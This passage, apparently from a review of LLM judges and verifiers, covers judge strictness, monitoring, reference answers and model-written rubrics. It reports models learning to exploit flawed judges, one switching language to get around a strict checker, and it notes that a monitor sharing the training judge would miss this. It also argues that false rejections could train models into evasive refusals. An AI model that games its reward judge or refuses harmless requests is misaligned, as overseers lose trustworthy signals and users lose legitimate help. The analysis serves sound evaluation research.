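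A judge's strictness can also change with what it has just read. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that verifiers became more lenient when their context included an earlier round of finding and fixing mistakes. If a judge evaluates one model in fresh conversations and another in a long session, their results could therefore differ only because the judge's strictness changed.

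### Monitoring deployed systems

A monitor usually looks for rare events, so false rejections can make up nearly all of its alarms, as in the earlier calculation for a million messages. The harm depends on how many alarms people have time to read.

In the earlier example, a judge raised 10,099 flags to catch all 100 bad messages. If analysts can read only 1,000 flags and pick them at random, they will find about ten of the bad messages. A second judge catches only 60 of the bad messages but wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 500. The analysts can read all of this judge's flags and find all 60 bad messages, about six times as many as with the first judge.

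Sorting the first judge's flags by confidence would help, provided that confidence separates true alarms from false ones. If the system blocks messages automatically, the number of flags people can read matters less, and the developer has to weigh the harm the system misses against the service users lose to false alarms.

Using one judge for both training and monitoring is also risky. In the experiments with added errors, some models learned to trigger false acceptances almost every time. A developer who monitored such a model with the same judge would miss the behaviour that training had encouraged. This is an inference from small arithmetic experiments, but it is a good reason to keep a separate monitor and measure its errors on the trained model's outputs.

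### Is strictness a tolerable cost?

Some argue that safety justifies overly strict judges. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, whose code reviewer was discussed earlier, argue this for training, where they consider catching mistakes more important than avoiding false alarms. Anthropic makes a similar case for its filters, and deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Gupta and Joshi consider rule-based rewards a sound choice because they are hard to exploit, even though they reject many correct answers.

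The training experiments support this view because models learned to work around even a checker that rejected nearly every right answer. Models can also behave well despite wrong verdicts in other settings. An assistant that answers safely is still safe when an evaluator marks it down, and Gemini kept 15 of the 18 right answers it had rejected.

Tanveer draws the opposite lesson from those 15 answers. The model kept them because it didn't act on its reviewer's criticism, so a poor reviewer did little damage and looked safe. Training the model to give criticism more weight could make its answers worse. Rohlfs and colleagues raised a related concern about MagicSchool, where there were so many false flags that analysts had trouble finding the real problems.

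The study of verifier thresholds checked 50 false rejections and found that 41 were simply wrong and only eight reflected a stricter but defensible reading, which makes the verifiers' strictness harder to defend. Making the verifiers more lenient raised balanced accuracy in all 15 combinations tested, although only six of the increases were statistically reliable. Accuracy rose because the verifiers had been too strict, not because they got better at telling right from wrong.

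False rejections could also train models to be evasive. If a safety judge rejects 40% of good answers to sensitive but harmless questions and accepts every refusal, a good answer earns 0.6 on average and a refusal earns 1, so training will favour refusals. This requires the judge to make two kinds of error, rejecting good answers and accepting unhelpful refusals of harmless requests. If it rejected those refusals too, the model would gain nothing by refusing.

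No experiment covered here tests that scenario, but the model that switched to Chinese shows how readily a model learns to get around a strict judge in training. That model still gave right answers in arithmetic, but in safety training the easiest way around the judge may be to say as little as possible.

Strict judges are easiest to justify in training, provided a model can satisfy them only by doing good work. They are hard to justify when a strong model revises whatever they reject, or when people have to review every output they flag. Before using a strict judge in those cases, a developer should find out how many good outputs it rejects.

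### Solving first and using reference answers

A judge can solve the problem first and use its own solution as a reference. Lin and colleagues found that this strengthens the correlation between how well a model judges and how well it solves. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases with ordinary step-by-step judging, and above 0.5 in 22 with the judge's own answer as a reference. The average increase was about 0.35.

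The method improves verdicts only if the judge is good at the task. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, it beat ordinary judging once the judge could answer more than half the questions itself. Below that, wrong references did more harm than good.

Solving first can also change the kind of error a judge makes. The judges in this study usually accepted too much, labelling 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than were. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will instead reject too many. If it solves 60% of problems, it will reject about 40% of the correct answers. In the self-review example, this judge would do worse than the original.

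A trustworthy reference solution avoids this, but new problems don't have one. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use reference solutions only to train the verifier. They show one copy of a model the correct solution, which makes mistakes in an attempt much easier to locate. They then train another copy, which sees only the problem and the attempt, to give the same feedback as the first.

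In one test, Qwen3-8B revised its answers for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that it originally solved less than a fifth of the time, it reached 27.4% accuracy with a trained verifier, while a model four times its size reached 17.8% without one. On the hardest science problems, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% with the trained verifier, but only to 2.1% with an untrained one. Training the verifier on correct verdicts alone helped very little, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning to explain what is wrong.

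The verifier's feedback also improved the model doing the work. Wu and Raghunathan used it to further train a model that ordinary training could no longer improve. The model's accuracy on first attempts at the hard problems, without any verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%.

These gains are impressive, but the problems suit the method because a model that starts near zero accuracy has almost no right answers for a wrong verdict to spoil. By the break-even condition, the same verifier could make a model worse if the model already answered 90% of problems correctly. Wu and Raghunathan didn't test that case.

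### Requiring more than one objection

Some remedies target false rejections directly. Nie and colleagues have a model propose specific errors in a proof, then ask 16 times whether each one is serious. They set the threshold for rejecting a proof using 100 proofs known to be valid, aiming to reject no more than 5% of valid ones. On new proofs from the Putnam competition for university students, the method rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs (4%) and caught 45 of 58 invalid ones (78%). Taking 16 votes on the whole proof caught none, because staying within the 5% limit required a threshold so high that no proof could fail.

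Finding faults in one step and checking them in a second works better than repeating the same verdict, perhaps because a false objection has to pass a separate check. Each job is also easier to do well on its own. The first step can look for every possible fault, since the second will discard most of the imaginary ones.

A second verifier can do something similar during training. Gupta and Joshi describe one that is consulted only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. Using it improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Because this verifier can only overturn rejections, it can't reduce false acceptances and may add some. Its own false-acceptance rate is unknown.

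To reduce false acceptances, researchers have trained judges on the phrases that fool them. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, this prevented all eight collapses that the original judges had caused. But when researchers searched for new phrases, the judges trained this way accepted 9% to 31% of them.

Using a judge from another model family is simpler and often helps, as the mathematics results and Tanveer's study suggest. Running a proposed repair or passing doubtful cases to a person adds evidence that another opinion from the same model can't provide.

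### When models write the criteria

Developers also ask models to write the answer keys, rubrics and tests that other judges use, so a mistake in these affects every later verdict. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models often leave out valid options when they write such criteria. Model-written test suites also reject valid work, but because they impose requirements that the problem doesn't state, as described earlier.

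Omissions are hard to find by reviewing the criteria because the missing answer isn't there for a reviewer to question. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in answer keys, models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as omissions. In a deployed system with more than 43,000 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one, though that ratio relies on a judge's opinion of what was missing.

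The researchers then used model-written keys as rewards in training. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with the true key on a task with a complete list of right answers, and 18.5 points lower on a synonym task. The second figure may be too high because the reference dictionary leaves out some synonyms, which would then count as wrong.

When GPT-5.1 could reason before listing the words that fit a simple rule, the F1 gap between its judging and its listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 write better test suites, though it did help Claude Opus, whose tests were still worse than its direct judgments.

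The best remedy for test suites was to run each one on a program known to be correct and discard it if the program failed. This cut false rejections from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but kept only 5% to 39% of the suites. Replacing each wrong expected output with a correct program's actual output recovered many of the others. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still caught at least 94% of wrong programs.

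The repair requires a correct program, which a developer may not have for a new task. The repair also shows that the models were good at choosing inputs that would expose a bug but often miscalculated what a correct program should return.
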